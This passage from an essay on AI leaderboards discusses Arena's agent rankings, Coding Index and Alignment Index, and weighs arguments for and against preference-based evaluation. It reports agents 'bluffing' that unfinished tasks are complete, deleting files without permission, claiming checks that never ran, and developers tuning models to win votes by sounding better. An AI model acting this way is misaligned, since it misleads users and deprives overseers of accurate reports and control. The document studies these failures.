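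*The RealHumanEval* (2024), by Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, studied more than 200 programmers as they solved coding tasks with help from language models, through either automatic suggestions or a chat window. Models with higher benchmark scores generally made the programmers more productive, though large gaps in scores did not bring equally large gains in productivity. The programmers' preferences did not track their productivity.

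That result is striking if preference is taken as a measure of usefulness, but it applies only loosely to Arena. The study inferred preferences from behavior such as how often programmers accepted a suggestion, whereas Arena voters compare two complete answers. The models it tested are also very old now. A programmer could reasonably accept many suggestions from a weak model and then spend the time saved fixing them. Suggestions from current models need less fixing, so acceptance may be a better sign of progress.

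### Agent Arena

Arena has since built a ranking that relies less on first impressions. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, evaluates models as agents with access to tools such as a command line or web search. In one week, users gave these agents 160,480 tasks, most often writing code, looking things up and planning. The agents used tools about 16 times per session on average. Users therefore often have a program they can judge by whether it works.

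Arena launched the ranking with five signals. One was the user's final approval or disapproval of a task, given by button. Another was whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints. Steerability measured whether the agent fixed something after a correction. The last two, drawn from the agent's software environment, were how quickly it recovered from its own command-line errors and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

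There are no votes between two answers. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and compares the results, much as a clinical trial compares treatments:

net improvement of A = average result with A − average result across all models

Random assignment matters because people might otherwise choose one model for easy tasks and another for hard ones. Even with random assignment, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. If three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the average is 60% and the best model gets +10. Adding a fourth model that succeeds on 80% raises the average to 65%, so the former leader drops to +5 even though it still succeeds on 70% of tasks.

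The newer Opus models do better here than in the text ranking. At the launch in June, Arena gave Opus 4.7 a net improvement of 9.5% and Opus 4.6 a net improvement of 8.1%. On August 13, Arena (2026) listed Opus 5 (High) at 12.19% and Opus 4.8 (High) at 9.78%. The June and August figures are relative to different averages, so they are not directly comparable. But new models usually raise the average, which would have lowered Opus 4.6's score by August. Opus 4.8 was therefore probably ahead of Opus 4.6 as an agent, even though it trails in the text ranking.

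GPT-6 Astra also does better as an agent than in ordinary chat. In a later Arena table, it has a net improvement of 15.15%, compared with 20.35% for Opus 5.5 at Max effort.

### Same text score, different coding score

Since November 2026, Arena has published separate indices for different kinds of agent work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 69 models, and its order on November 22 differed considerably from the order in that day's text ranking.

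| Model | Text ranking | Coding Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st (1527) | 7th (1291) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2nd (1520) | below 15th |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3rd (1512) | 4th (1327, preliminary) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th (1507) | 5th (1315) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8th (1502) | 1st (1487) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9th (1502) | 10th (1263) |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | below 15th | 8th (1279) |

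Five of these models are in the top fifteen of both lists, and the correlation between their two orders is only 0.1. Five models are too few to say much about the two rankings in general, but they illustrate how little two lists can agree on the order of top models.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same score in the text ranking, but Fable 5.2 leads by 224 points on the Coding Index. The text ranking accurately reflected what people preferred in chat, but it couldn't show a large gain in a different kind of work.

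Some of that gain still depends on users' reactions. The Coding Index page breaks the index down into task completion, praise and complaints, steerability, and reliability on the command line. Fable 5.2 leads the overall index by 107 points, but on task completion alone it is second, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its lead over Fable 5.1 is 224 points overall and 95 on task completion. Fable 5.2 therefore completes more work than its predecessor, but the other signals account for much of the difference in their overall scores.

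### The limits of agent signals

A user's approval of finished work is better evidence of helpfulness than a vote on a single answer, because the user has had a chance to try the result. But it still depends on the user's judgment. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may approve the work, which would count in the agent's favor.

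How the signals are defined also affects the order of the models. Suppose Old makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes nine of them when the user complains, while New makes two mistakes and fixes one. Under the original definition of steerability, Old scores 90% and New 50%, even though New made fewer mistakes. To correct this, Arena changed the signal on September 30 so that it now rewards turns that needed no correction. Twelve days later it fixed a similar flaw in the command-line signal, which had ignored sessions without errors. Many models' scores shifted as a result.

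The old definitions tended to lower the best models' scores, because these models make fewer mistakes to recover from. A newer model could therefore have looked worse than its predecessor even though the signal involved no votes. Measuring outcomes instead of preferences removes one source of inversions but can introduce others.

On October 8, Arena added the Alignment Index, which measures failures that a satisfied user might never discover. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and counts unauthorized actions, false attributions and deceptive claims that work is complete. Arena's examples include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that never took place. Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score near the top, and Arena reports that newer generations generally do better.

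GPT-6.1 Sol scores 5 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking, a margin that could be chance. Someone choosing an agent to manage their files has good reason to care more about the Alignment Index than about that difference. Arena announced the index together with a $200 million investment in the company, so Arena also has a commercial interest in showing that it measures more than popularity.

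*Computer Agent Arena* compares pairs of anonymous computer-operating agents under matched conditions, and records their capabilities and behavior as well as people's preferences. It collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents, or about 370 battles per agent. The square-root rule for Arena scores would give intervals of about ±33 points, too wide to rank most successive models reliably.

### The case for preference

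The questions in fixed tests are often public, so a model can be trained on them and repeat the answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes a review of 55 studies of this problem, which found no method that reliably detects it across different kinds of models and leaks. Memorizing answers is much less useful on Arena, where people vote on responses to prompts that are mostly new each day.

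A benchmark can also mark good work as wrong. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, it found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. When a user has asked for a program and can see it running, her judgment is a better guide than such a benchmark to whether it does what she wanted.

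Many requests have no correct answer to test for. Someone who wants a wedding speech or a gentler version of an angry email can judge the result better than any benchmark can. Even for factual questions, a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't follow it. Arena makes this point about its factuality ranking, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chat model has to communicate well. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* likewise describes the company's aim as evaluation "grounded in real-world uses".

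This is a strong argument for measuring preference, especially when the user is a good judge of the response. It applies well to the wedding speech but much less well to a question about drug interactions, which the user asks because she doesn't know the answer.

### The case against it

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical queries, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. In their essay, they argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they are equally skeptical of benchmarks.

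Their evidence doesn't quite support this conclusion. They rely on Singh and colleagues' findings about private testing and unequal access to data, which show how a company might raise its score, but not why people choose one answer over another. Arena's factuality results are better evidence. If votes mostly tracked content quality, the most popular models should also be clearly more accurate, and they are not. Still, "persuasiveness" is too narrow a word for everything else that wins votes. Clear explanations, useful examples and writing at the right level all help the reader without making an answer's individual claims more likely to be true.

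The objection about long tasks is convincing for the text ranking, which didn't show Fable 5.2's large gain in coding. Any ranking based on short chats would probably have missed it. The objection is much less convincing for Agent Arena, which follows long tasks and didn't exist when Singh and colleagues wrote.

Landgrebe and Smith also invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people target it. A model wins more votes mainly by being better until developers tune their models for Arena, when it can also win votes by sounding better, as the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick did. This weakens the link between votes and ability. The same could happen to the newer signals. A developer seeking a higher place on Agent Arena could train its agent to present every result in a way that invites praise, and some of that praise would come from users who hadn't yet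 noticed what was missing.
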